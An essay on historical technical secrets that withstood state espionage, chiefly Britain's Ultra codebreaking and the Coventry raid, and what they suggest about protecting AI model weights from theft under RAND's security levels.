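# Technical secrets that withstood state espionage for years, and what they imply for AI model weights

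## What it means for a secret to survive a determined state

States have long spied on one another's technical work, including ciphers, aircraft, satellites and bombs. The newest target is the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and suitable computers can run the model. People who argue about AI policy often treat the theft of the best models' weights as inevitable, on the grounds that no secret survives a state determined to steal it.

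The usual examples of technical secrets that survived a determined state are Ultra, the intelligence Britain drew from German ciphers in the Second World War; Corona, the early American reconnaissance satellites; the first stealth aircraft; and the codebreaking knowledge that IBM and the US National Security Agency held back when they made the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s. Whether they count depends on what exactly "survived" means.

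### The claim in its strong form

The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, came close to saying that a state eventually gets every secret it badly wants. Its task force on secrecy, whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. The task force advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital, and held that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. It wrote that, given time, a determined and unscrupulous adversary "can usually penetrate" the secrecy of an open society.

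These were guesses by well-placed people, not based on a count of secrets. They also didn't separate theft from independent rediscovery. The Soviet Union learned about America's wartime nuclear work very quickly despite its high classification. Britain and China built hydrogen bombs without much delay, which the task force took as a sign that a competent group can often work such things out for itself. Rediscovery can end a monopoly without any successful spying, but the claim being tested here is about theft.

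Whether a secret can survive a determined state matters because people base policy on the answer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a 2024 letter, quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He concluded that keeping models closed would fail to stop China and would mainly handicap America's allies and smaller organisations. That argument has some force if theft is certain, but much less if theft is only likely, or likely only against weak defences.

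One sound counterexample would refute the claim that a determined state will eventually steal any secret. But a defender of the claim can reply that the state didn't want the secret badly enough, or that it will still get it someday. A fair test therefore needs evidence that the state tried to steal the secret, and a set period after which the secret counts as having survived.

Even if four secrets did survive, out of an unknown number that states went after, they would show that survival is possible but not how likely it is for any particular secret. People cite Ultra and Corona because those secrets are famous for having lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often secrets last. A secret with only a one-in-ten chance of surviving will sometimes survive.

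### What model weights are, and why a state might want them

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". For the leading models of 2024, the file already ran to terabytes, according to a report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The file is worth stealing because a model costs far less to use than to produce. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A thief would still need to know the model's architecture, but might infer it from the structure of the weights.

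A thief can also run the model without the developer monitoring what users ask, and can train it to stop refusing requests.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of the best models to come less from selling access and more from using them inside the laboratory to do AI research. A model that can automate that research could speed up the development of its successors. Rival states would then have further strong reasons to steal it, or to stop one another from having it.

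How long model weights have to stay secret depends on which harm the defender fears. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, discusses this in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo grants that in a race between countries, the next generation of models reduces the value of the theft, though a thief might still gain years. Newer models hardly matter for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on.

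RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, who by Nevo's account spend several days and up to $1,000. SL2 is meant for professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 covers criminal syndicates with up to $1 million, and disgruntled employees, who have less money but more access. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence services, at up to $10 million each; the top states can run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, each comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND requires only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts most such operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible for the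 time being. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* put those companies at roughly SL3 in 2026.

### Four questions to put to every case

A technical secret is usually several secrets. Its holder may be hiding that a thing exists, what it is for, how well it performs, how it works, or the working object itself. A spy can obtain some of these without obtaining the rest.

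In an invented example, a navy develops a submarine battery that lasts forty days. The boats carrying it sail from a harbour that anyone can photograph, and a rival navy soon learns that the battery exists and what it is for. A bribed clerk then sells the rival the forty-day figure. But the recipe for one chemical layer inside the battery never leaves the factory, and ten years later the rival still cannot make the battery. It knows the battery's existence, purpose and performance, but not the method of making it. If the rival's agents then stole a battery off the dock, it could power one boat and might get some clues about how to build more.

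A stolen copy of a model's weights does everything the original does, so the theft alone is the whole loss. AI companies also announce their models and publish performance figures, so adversaries know the models exist. A historical secret that lasted because nobody suspected it existed is therefore weaker evidence about weights than one that lasted after the adversary knew what to look for. The Defense Science Board, despite its pessimism, drew a similar distinction. It thought secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and of little use for basic research.

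So for each case we first ask which layer the keeper hid, and then from whom. Britain hid Ultra from Germany, but much less successfully from the Soviet Union. The Board suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

The third question is how long the secret survived. Survival ends when the adversary learns the secret, which can be decades before the public does, and keepers have been confident about secrets that an adversary already had. The fourth question is how hard the adversary tried. This is the most difficult of the four to answer, because the evidence is in the adversary's own archives. The strong claim depends on it, because a secret that nobody looked for has not been tested.

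### The case for pessimism

Nevo's skepticism is based on past breaches. Attackers have breached Iran's secret nuclear programme, most US government agencies and most US national security agencies, many of the agencies more than once. RAND's list also includes American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. Nevo's explanation is that a computer system has millions of physical and conceptual parts, nearly all of them unknown to its owners, and that a great many of these parts can compromise its security.

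In an operation that began in 2019, hackers whom investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and hid a backdoor in its routine updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor. The hackers then chose more than 200 of them to exploit by hand, including the Pentagon and the US Treasury, and went undetected for about 14 months.

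People are a weakness too. Nevo doubts that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees and be 98 percent confident, for each one, that they would never steal the weights. Even if the company had 50 such employees and gave them all full read access, the chance that none of them would steal the weights would be 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over one third.

That calculation assumes that employees decide independently and that anyone who wants to take the file can. The 98 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. The result also depends heavily on the head count, and with ten people instead of 50, the chance of no leak rises to 82 percent. Nevo uses the calculation to argue for giving fewer people direct access, not to prove that theft is inevitable.

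Some people on internet forums about AI risk have argued more bluntly that a group of more than about 100 people probably cannot make the effort needed to keep digital information secret. They reason that an unknown flaw in a common operating system sells for around $1 million, so an attacker who knows which machine to target can probably get into it for less than $10 million, and that disconnecting the machine from the internet does not guarantee protection. The number 100 looks like a rule of thumb, since nothing in the argument leads to it. But the price is a serious point, because RAND's scale allows $10 million for a routine state operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one. The argument also applies only to digital secrets. Britain did not keep Ultra on networked computers, so Ultra could disprove the general claim without disproving this narrower one.

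The breaches prove less than their number suggests, because it is a count of organisations and the strong claim is about secrets. Nevo points out that the SolarWinds hackers took documents from the Pentagon but did not have access to everything there. However, national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of, so a count of publicly known breaches is bound to be too low.

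The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about defending against a determined state. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo thinks the evidence shows plainly that standard industry practice is not enough, but also thinks the second group overstates its case, because countries are known to have wanted some information and never obtained it. Nevo gave no examples in the interview. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, which would make little sense if no defence could work.

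### What would count as success

Planning for a secret to survive a state's efforts forever is hopeless, so a usable standard needs a time limit. A commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* proposed one in 2024, after calling for "state proof" security and being told that no such thing exists. By the commenter's definition, even a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. "Top priority" meant one of the three cyberattacks that the Chinese state ranked highest that year, carried out by the kind of attacker RAND describes for SL5.

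This standard is modest in that it accepts a real chance of loss, but it is still harder to meet than the Defense Science Board would have thought likely. If the risk stays constant, an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for two years means a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year and an average life of 9 to 19 years. The Board's guess of a five-year average implies about a 67 percent chance of lasting two years. Over ten years at the risk the standard allows, the chance that nobody has stolen the weights is 33 to 59 percent. That might be acceptable for a model that better ones will soon replace, but it would be inadequate if the model could help someone build a weapon.

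The second commenter rejected even this. The commenter first took "top priority" to mean one of the three highest aims of the whole Chinese state, and flatly ruled out two years of protection against that. After the first commenter explained that it meant the attacker RAND describes for SL5, the second softened the verdict but still did not think it reasonable to expect to protect a file in use for two years. The second commenter said that RAND's measures left out a whole set of ordinary spying techniques, and that no company would adopt them anyway because the isolation they demand would practically shut it down. Drawing on experience in formal security work, the commenter described clients who asked for high assurance, refused the only measures that would provide it and then installed something weaker. That testimony deserves weight as evidence of what companies will tolerate, but neither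 verdict on the two years was supported by a case or a calculation.

The words "in use" are important to the objection because a secret its owner has to work with every day is harder to keep than one locked in a vault. Ultra was valuable only if British commanders acted on it, and the enemy whose messages they were reading could see those actions.

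## Ultra: how Britain hid its codebreaking from Germany, 1940 to 1945

For five years Britain read much of Germany's most secret radio traffic and acted on it, while the German forces kept using the same cipher machine. The most important part of the secret was that Britain had broken the cipher at all. If the German staff had believed this, they could probably have ended the break by altering the machine, even without knowing how the break worked.

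### How the Poles and the British read Enigma

The Enigma machine looked like a typewriter with lamps. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired rotors to a reflector. The reflector sent the current back by another path to light the lamp of the cipher letter. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. To read the message, the receiver needed a machine set to the same daily key, which fixed the choice and order of the rotors, their ring settings, the plug connections and a basic starting position.

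Each message also had its own starting position, three letters that the operator had to convey to the receiver. Until 1940, German Army operators typed those three letters twice and sent the six cipher letters that came out. The first and fourth cipher letters therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Poland hired three young mathematicians in 1932 to attack Enigma, and one of them, Marian Rejewski, spotted this weakness within months. *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) notes that the Germans missed it for nearly a decade. *Der Fall WICHER* (Meyer), a declassified paper written for the US National Security Agency, reports that the Poles also had a photograph of three months of German keys. Rejewski used such material to work out the wiring inside the rotors. In the summer of 1939, weeks before the war,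 the Poles explained their methods to the British and gave them a machine.

Germany dropped the double typing by the spring of 1940. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, then depended mainly on "cribs", guesses at the wording of part of a message. A machine called the bombe tested a crib against one rotor setting after another. An Army machine with five rotors to choose from had 60 possible rotor orders, each with 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions, or about a million settings. Ten plugs could connect the letters in roughly 150 trillion ways, but the bombe did not have to try them all. At each rotor setting, it started from one assumed plug connection and traced the consequences through the crib. Nearly all wrong settings soon led to a contradiction.

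This method was fragile. In November 1942, after British forces captured German Army keys in North Africa, the Germans stopped sending the routine messages that had supplied cribs, which Meyer records set the British back for some time. Changes to the machine could have done far more damage. Otto Buggisch, a mathematician in the German Army's cipher service, told Allied interrogators after the war that the fast rotor moved too regularly and the other two moved too seldom. He said the machine should have used more than three rotors, chosen from a set of more than five, and that operators should have been able to rewire the reflector. American analysts concluded in 1946 that improving any one of these features "could easily have pushed the plugboard Enigma beyond the reach" of the Allies.

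Fritz Menzer, a German cipher designer, had devised a rotor with adjustable notches that would have strengthened Enigma by making its rotors move irregularly. By February 1943 the manufacturer had the tools ready to produce it, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the rotors, and a factory was close to finishing them when the war ended.

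### Who knew, and how a commander saw a message

Churchill kept the first list of readers short. He admitted the heads of Fighter Command and Bomber Command on condition that they told no subordinates and opened the boxes themselves. Within three weeks the list had 31 people, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In September 1941 he complained to the intelligence and service chiefs about the "dangerously large circulation" of a summary of German fuel shipments to North Africa.

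It took far more people than that to produce the intelligence. More than 10,000 people, all sworn to silence, eventually worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations, according to The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection*. They worked in separate sections, known by the huts that had first housed them. For naval messages, Hut 8 found the keys, Hut 10 broke the weather ciphers that supplied many of the cribs, and Hut 4 translated the decrypts and sent them by teleprinter to the Admiralty. Few of them learned how their work was used. In 1941 the Admiralty worked out the battleship *Bismarck*'s course before the relevant decrypts arrived, but many at Bletchley believed for decades that they had located the ship.

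This compartmentation hid the details of the codebreaking much better than its existence. Meyer thinks that thousands of people in Britain, America and the war theatres knew the Allies were reading high-level German signals, possibly including some aircrew shot down over Europe. Hardly anyone knew which radio links and keys Bletchley was reading, by what method, or how quickly.

Britain set up Special Liaison Units to deliver the intelligence to generals abroad. These were small parties attached to each headquarters entitled to receive it, and they served in the Mediterranean and Europe from 1940. The US War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) gives the fullest rules for them among these sources. Britain and the United States agreed those regulations for the war against Japan, so some details may have differed in Europe.

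Under those rules, a message reached the headquarters in a special cipher, or under special machine settings, that only the unit held. The unit deciphered it and took it to an officer on the list. He normally read it in a reserved room, and he could not carry it on his person or send it out of the headquarters. The unit kept a record of every copy. At army level and below, it then took the paper back and destroyed it, normally as soon as the officer had acted on it. Officers could keep the paper for fewer hours at headquarters nearer the enemy. If the position looked dangerous, the unit's senior officer could destroy everything. The units took their security orders from London, and the local general controlled them only for administration and discipline.

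The standard list of Ultra readers at an army headquarters had six posts: the commander, the chief of staff, a deputy for each, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Army groups and higher headquarters added the senior planning, signals and signals intelligence officers. Anyone else needed approval from London or Washington. Each reader signed an undertaking, lost access on leaving the post, and was not supposed to move to a job with a risk of capture. Lower formations received only operational orders, worded so that nobody could trace them to a decrypt.

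Bletchley also read Tunny, a teleprinter cipher that carried long messages between German headquarters, and its history gives some idea of how much the number of people in on the secret mattered. Meyer estimates that probably fewer than 100 people, all at Bletchley, knew what Bletchley was learning from Tunny. Commanders who received the results could easily suppose they came from Enigma. The Germans repeatedly suspected Enigma but never lost confidence in Tunny, and Meyer infers that any leaks about Enigma came from its wider circle of readers and junior staff. That is plausible, but the Tunny secret was also easier to keep for other reasons. Decrypting the messages took about a week, so they rarely prompted sudden action that the enemy would notice, and there was no earlier break of Tunny for Germany to discover.

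### The captured Poles

Germany had learned in the autumn of 1939 that Poland had broken Enigma. After the conquest of Poland, German cryptanalysts found decrypts of German messages among captured papers. Members of the Polish cipher bureau caught in Czechoslovakia admitted under questioning that they had broken the cipher. Investigators also discovered that a section of the Warsaw bureau had worked under extraordinary security, and that two mathematics students from Poznań had drawn suspiciously large salaries.

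The Germans did not find out how the Poles had broken Enigma. The officers who talked had been too senior to know the details. The young mathematicians who did know them had escaped, or at least the Germans never questioned them about it. Meyer writes that the Germans "were told, but not shown". Rivalry also kept the evidence from Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the armed forces' high command. An Army officer held on to the Polish documents and told Fenner only that they proved Enigma had been broken. Fenner never saw them and still doubted the story after the war.

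The Germans re-examined Enigma and found the flaw in the double typing. But they reasoned that exploiting it would take either a special deciphering machine or a long run on Hollerith equipment, the punched-card machines of the day. They doubted that the Poles had managed so large a task, but the Poles had built a machine for it. The Germans abolished the double typing, raised the number of plug pairs from six to ten, and investigated no further.

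The question of whether Enigma had been broken came up again in 1943 or 1944, when two Polish officers whom Germany had held since 1940 confirmed that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before the war. German witnesses later disagreed about how freely the two had talked. The officers could not describe the method and were not sure when a German change had stopped the reading. The interrogator did not press for details, and the Germans decided that Enigma was no longer being read.

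### The fourth rotor

In the spring and summer of 1941 the Royal Navy captured keys and codebooks from two German weather ships and the submarine U-110. In June and July Bletchley read the main naval cipher without delay. Deutsch writes in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* that the German surface supply organisation was annihilated within a few weeks. U-boats attacked only one of some fifty Allied convoys in the North Atlantic in that period.

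The German Navy reviewed its ciphers in October 1941 and found no problem, according to a bibliography's summary of Mulligan's *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (1985). Ratcliff's *Search for Security* describes a pattern of flawed methods in the navy's surviving inquiries and a refusal to take rather obvious signs seriously. The investigators blamed Allied agents and, above all, Allied radar and other location equipment. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wanted better security anyway, according to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology.

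On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor and to their own cipher, which Bletchley called Shark. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* explains why the result was so bad for Britain. Bletchley had worked out the new rotor's wiring in December 1941. The rotor could not swap places with the others, so the number of rotor orders stayed at 336, but its 26 positions multiplied the bombes' work by 26. A search of 60 rotor orders that had taken 17 hours would now take 442. At about the same time the Germans introduced a new edition of the codebook that U-boats used for weather reports, which deprived Bletchley of its cribs.

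Bletchley read almost nothing from the Atlantic U-boats for more than ten months. U-boats and other German forces sank 129 ships in June 1942, 136 in July and 117 in August, according to the Naval Historical Review. The missing decrypts explain only part of these losses, because the United States had just entered the war and its ships at first sailed off its coast without convoys.

On 30 October 1942 three British sailors took the new weather codebook from the sinking U-559 near Port Said, and two of them drowned. The codebook gave Bletchley cribs again, and Bletchley found that the U-boats left the fourth rotor in its neutral position when they sent weather reports, which made the machine behave like the old three-rotor one. On 13 December Bletchley could again tell the Admiralty where U-boats were. Erskine thinks that without the capture Shark would have stayed unbroken at least until faster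 bombes arrived in June 1943.

Germany's ordinary precautions had deprived Britain of its most valuable naval source, although no German knew the source existed. If the German operators had used the fourth rotor for every message, Britain's careful handling of Ultra could not have brought the source back.

### What German investigators knew in 1943 and 1944

By then the German Navy had plenty of evidence that the Allies were reading its messages. Between 3 and 11 August 1943 Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous at sea. That month the Abwehr, German military intelligence, passed on a report that the Allies were reading the orders to U-boats. The report came from an agent in a high position in the US Navy Department, whom the Abwehr considered its best in Washington. In March 1944 the Allies sank a U-boat and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean, without first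 arranging an aircraft sighting that could have explained the attack.

The naval staff left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason. Radar was a reasonable explanation. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* confirms that Allied airborne radar was the main threat to U-boats in direct combat through most of the war. Direction finding, which locates a ship by its radio transmissions, could explain many other losses. Treason could explain almost anything, since a traitor who sold the daily keys would produce the same results as a codebreaker who worked them out.

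The Germans therefore tried to protect the keys. They gave U-boat officers secret codewords that altered the settings, spread traffic over more keys and, after the Indian Ocean sinkings, issued special settings to each boat. These measures made Bletchley's work harder but did not stop it. The German Navy conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read its U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but it assumed the enemy had needed captured or betrayed material to do so.

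The Germans trusted Enigma because it had so many possible settings. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* recounts that the machine's maker advertised it in the 1920s with a figure of 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. Numbers that large make it impossible to try every setting, but they don't protect against a method like the bombe's, which avoids most of them, or against operators who send the same phrases every morning. German experts might have noticed the repeated phrases, but the services did not let them monitor real German traffic. They instead tested the machine as the manual said people should use it. Walter Fricke, an Army cryptanalyst, told interrogators that his colleagues had always wanted to attack their own side's messages as they would an enemy's but never got the chance.

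The German Navy finally made a serious attempt to test Enigma's security in July 1944, when it asked a lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study the machine with a small staff. Frowein had no previous experience of Enigma, but within six months he had found a way to break a key with a crib of 25 letters, according to Weierud and Zabell (Meyer says 50). The Navy ordered changes to the rotors, but too late to matter.

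Historians differ on how much Germany suspected. Ratcliff finds that the many German investigations all concluded that the ciphers were secure. Meyer argues that by 1944 the Germans acted as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma. In late 1942 the Luftwaffe's signals chief had called Enigma only "50 percent secure" and banned sending operational orders by radio. An Army war diary from 1944 included a discussion of breaking the machine with "an extensive cryptanalytic auxiliary device", and early in 1945 the armed forces ordered tens of thousands of devices to replace Enigma.

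Meyer's evidence shows that doubts about Enigma were more widespread than senior German officers admitted after the war, but not that they knew the Allies were solving it. Most of the changes make sense as precautions against traitors and captures, and a staff convinced that Enigma was broken would probably not have postponed Menzer's rotor. Meyer also concludes that the length of the break doesn't prove that Britain's security rules preserved it, since Britain kept reading Enigma even after the Germans learned of the Polish success.

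### The convoy ciphers

Germany was also reading British naval messages, which could have exposed Ultra. According to The Independent, the German Navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, broke the Atlantic convoy cipher in March 1942. The Admiralty used Bletchley decrypts to compile reports of U-boat positions. When the Allies radioed such a report in a cipher the B-Dienst could read, Dönitz's staff could compare it with their boats' actual positions.

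In April 1943 the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, solved an Allied report that placed five U-boats within 150 miles of a point in mid-Atlantic. An account on Weapons and Warfare quotes Dönitz's war diary, where he called it "disquieting" that the Allies suspected boats in exactly that area. None there had used its radio for several days, so direction finding could not explain the report. A few days later he replaced his communications chief, partly over such worries. The successor, Ludwig Stummel, assured him that repeated and thorough investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable.

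The British Navy had been no more willing to doubt its own ciphers. Deutsch says it ignored mounting signs for years that they had been broken. Ultra confirmed it in 1943, he says, when a signal to U-boats revealed that its information came from decrypted British messages. A US Navy list, *Case of Presumed and Confirmed Compromise*, shows that the Germans sent nearly all such information in a special officers' cipher, which enciphered each message twice. Bletchley often broke this cipher too, though often a week or more late.

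Britain then replaced its ciphers, and Germany lost its best source on what the Admiralty knew. Both navies had explained away circumstantial evidence that their ciphers were broken, but the British learned the truth from decrypted German messages. Dönitz had only a list of U-boat positions known to the Allies, and his experts could always suggest a way the Allies might have obtained it without codebreaking.

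### How hard Germany looked

German spies in Britain were in no position to expose the codebreaking. Britain caught the agents Germany sent and used them to send back false reports, an arrangement known as the Double-Cross system, so it would have controlled anything they reported about Bletchley. Deutsch knows of no other case in which one side turned an enemy's entire spy ring so thoroughly. Ultra helped because decrypted German messages showed the British which deceptions the Germans believed.

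Double-Cross did not cover prisoners, refugees or Washington, and Germany followed up leads from these sources poorly. Meyer reports that an Allied prisoner in North Africa told interrogators about a huge "park" of Hollerith machines that Britain and America ran jointly, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody pursued this. Late in 1943 a German officer who had escaped from the Americans reported that they had a large deciphering organisation with the same kind of equipment, but the Germans could not confirm it. When the Germans occupied southern France in 1942, they were too busy to search for the French codebreaking section. They arrested Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had worked with the Poles, but he did not reveal the Enigma work. They also seem to have imprisoned some of the Polish codebreakers at the Spanish border without realising who they were.

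Germany's own secrecy rules helped protect Ultra. A 1940 directive from Hitler restricted what each office could learn, so nobody had both pieces of evidence. The Navy's high command apparently never heard about the Polish break, and the cryptanalysts at the armed forces' high command did not know about the agent's report from Washington.

Germany repeatedly investigated whether its ciphers were safe, but it mostly examined its own machines, keys and personnel. There is little sign that it made a sustained effort to spy on Allied codebreakers. The Soviet Union, which had a source inside Bletchley, learned much more. Ultra is therefore a weaker test of protection against theft than its reputation suggests. If the Washington report was what it appeared to be, a spy had obtained the most dangerous part of the secret by August 1943, and Ultra survived because the German Navy did not act on the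 report.

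## Using a secret advantage without revealing it: Coventry and the convoys

Britain gained from Ultra only when it acted on it, and every action gave Germany some evidence about where the information had come from. Wartime regulations for Ultra, which the NSA has released, warned that one "ill-considered action" could prompt the enemy to make changes that would "deprive us of knowledge of his operations on all fronts". (A company that serves an AI model to customers also uses its secret every day, though the use gives away different things.)

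Something similar happened on a small scale in North Africa. Allied codebreakers learned, very late, where the Germans were about to attack a sector held by the US 1st Division. Someone radioed a warning to the units there over an insecure system, and the attack failed. The Germans then drastically revised their low-grade tactical codes, which had been a main source of Allied intelligence throughout the campaign. In a discussion recorded in an NSA document, participants asked whether it would have been better to suffer the setback and keep the source. But the Germans may have overheard the warning itself. If so, the Allies lost the source through careless handling and could have stopped the attack without losing it.

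### The claim that Churchill let Coventry burn

In the most famous story about this dilemma, Churchill supposedly knew that Coventry would be bombed but left it without extra protection so that the Germans would not suspect that their cipher had been broken. More than 400 German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands, on the night of 14 November 1940 and killed over 500 people. F. W. Winterbotham, the RAF officer who had supervised the Special Liaison Units, recalled in his 1974 book *The Ultra Secret* that a decrypt naming Coventry arrived at about 3 p.m. that day and that he telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries.

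Two other popular books soon told the story differently, and McIver (2002) compares the versions in *Myth*. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill learned of the target two days ahead. William Stevenson wrote that Churchill got the news through the spymaster William Stephenson, who advised him to let the city burn. These accounts can't all be right, and Winterbotham was writing entirely from memory. His book also repeated Bletchley's mistaken belief that decrypts had located the *Bismarck*, as The Open University notes.

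Historians began rebutting the Coventry story almost at once. According to Strange History (2015), N. E. Evans published a detailed case against it in 1976, but David Irving repeated it in 1991 in a book about Churchill. The wartime files are now open, so historians can check what the British knew on each day.

### What the British knew by 13 November

German bombers found their targets at night with radio beams. An aircraft flew along one beam, and other beams crossed it near the target to show the crew when to release the bombs. A specialist unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used the most accurate version of the system to start fires that the rest of the force could aim at.

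By 11 November, days before the raid, Bletchley had broken a long signal to Kampfgruppe 100 about an operation called Moonlight Sonata, according to a review of the decrypts by the aviation history website Ghost Bombers. The signal gave no date and named no city, but it revealed that the unit would transmit a tuning signal at 1 p.m. GMT on the day of the operation, so the British knew what to listen for. It also listed number codes for the crews to use in the air, including four for target areas 1 to 4 and one for the word "Korn", German for grain.

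Early on 12 November the British had a second decrypt, of an order telling the beam stations to prepare for three new targets. R. V. Jones, a scientist in Air Intelligence, plotted the bearings and found that the targets were Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. But this message had no date either, and as McIver points out, nothing in it connected these cities with Moonlight Sonata.

The best clue came from a prisoner, Max Probst, a bomber pilot whom British gunners had shot down on 9 November. He told a cellmate, who was an informer, about a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham due between the 15th and the 20th. Ghost Bombers' *Misdirection* recounts that the officer who reported this on 12 November advised caution, because Probst was an untested source and a liaison officer had that afternoon mentioned "pretty definite information" that the target was London and the area around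 it.

A captured German map also pointed to London. It came from the air corps that had sent the Moonlight Sonata signal, and it had parts of south-east England numbered 1 to 4. The Air Staff reasonably but mistakenly took these for the four target areas in the decrypt. During the raid, a pathfinder over Coventry reported bombs falling in areas 1 and 3, from which Ghost Bombers concludes that the numbers in the signal referred to parts of Coventry.

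Bletchley then became temporarily unable to break the German Air Force keys. It issued no report between 1.15 a.m. on 13 November and 2.40 a.m. on the 15th, by which time the bombing had gone on for more than seven hours. *History detective*, in The Week, quotes a diary in which the codebreaker Keith Batey recalled the failure with dismay. The decrypt that Winterbotham dated to 3 p.m. on the 14th falls within this gap. Jones, who received the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham, also said there had been no such message.

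### The afternoon of 14 November

The Air Staff drew up its counter-plan, Cold Water, without waiting to learn the target. The plan survives in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940*. Orders went out at 3 a.m. on 14 November. The RAF was to jam the beams, patrol over German airfields, bomb the beam transmitters near Cherbourg, raid a German city, and concentrate as many night fighters and anti-aircraft guns as possible against the attackers.

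Churchill received a briefing note that day, quoted in Ghost Bombers' *Wednesday 13 November*. The Air Staff expected the raid between the 15th and the 20th, "probably in the vicinity of London". If further information pointed to Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere, the Air Staff hoped to get instructions out in time.

At 2 p.m. British time (1 p.m. GMT), listeners picked up the tuning signal, and direction finding traced it to Kampfgruppe 100's base at Vannes in Brittany. The raid was coming that night, a day earlier than the British had expected. By 3 p.m., according to Ghost Bombers, the British had found that the beams crossed over Coventry. At 4.15 p.m. the RAF's commands received the order to carry out Cold Water. The first bombs fell soon after 7 p.m.

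Churchill had meanwhile set off for a weekend in Oxfordshire. According to his biographer Gilbert (2008), he opened a box of secret intelligence in the car and told the driver to turn back, because he would not spend a peaceful night in the country while London was under heavy attack. He sent the Downing Street typists home and two of his secretaries to a deep shelter. Then he went up to the Air Ministry roof and waited for a raid on London that never came. One of those secretaries, John Colville, wrote in his diary that the Air Ministry was finding it hard to determine the target.

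Coventry was better defended than it had been at the start of the month. After an earlier raid, a minister had complained to Churchill about the city's poor protection, and Churchill had ordered more anti-aircraft defences. Twelve light guns arrived on 12 November to join 40 heavy ones, and extra barrage balloons arrived on the day of the raid. Ghost Bombers reports that the RAF's 121 night-fighter sorties against the bombers led to two brief combats and one claim of a damaged bomber. The fighters with radar made only 11 radar contacts, and just one led to a sighting. On some types of fighter, the exhaust glow dazzled the pilot. The officer responsible for Cold Water had warned that if the Germans concentrated on one city, "no matter what we do, serious superficial damage will be done".

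### What is still uncertain about Coventry

It isn't clear what Churchill saw. Gilbert says he read the briefing note just after midday and a later message in the car, while according to Ghost Bombers he read the note itself in the car. A file on the daily delivery of decrypts to Churchill is missing, and the surviving daily briefings begin only in March 1941. It is also unclear when he learned that the beams crossed over Coventry. If Colville's diary is right about the evening on the roof, Churchill still hadn't heard hours after the RAF began acting on the news. Jones remembered going home that night still wondering where the raid would be.

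Someone might also have guessed the target earlier. Bletchley had noticed that German cover names sometimes began with the same letter as the place they hid. Oldenburg, for example, meant Oslo. Few German nouns begin with "Co", which makes "Korn" a natural cover name for Coventry. But Jones thought the word described how a radar screen looked under jamming, and even after the raid Bletchley only tentatively took it to mean Coventry. Two weeks later, a German crew used "Korn" while bombing Southampton. In 1993 a former RAF listener recalled an intercept on the afternoon of the 14th that meant "attack Korn", but he gave no reference and said that nobody understood the word at the time.

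British offices withheld useful information from each other. Jones never saw the report on Probst. The RAF's listening service did not share its beam measurements with Bletchley's codebreakers, apparently because one officer feared that outside information would "contaminate" the decrypts. Those measurements could have served as cribs for the key that the beam stations used. Nobody chose to sacrifice Coventry, but if Ultra's security harmed the city, it was probably through this sort of withholding.

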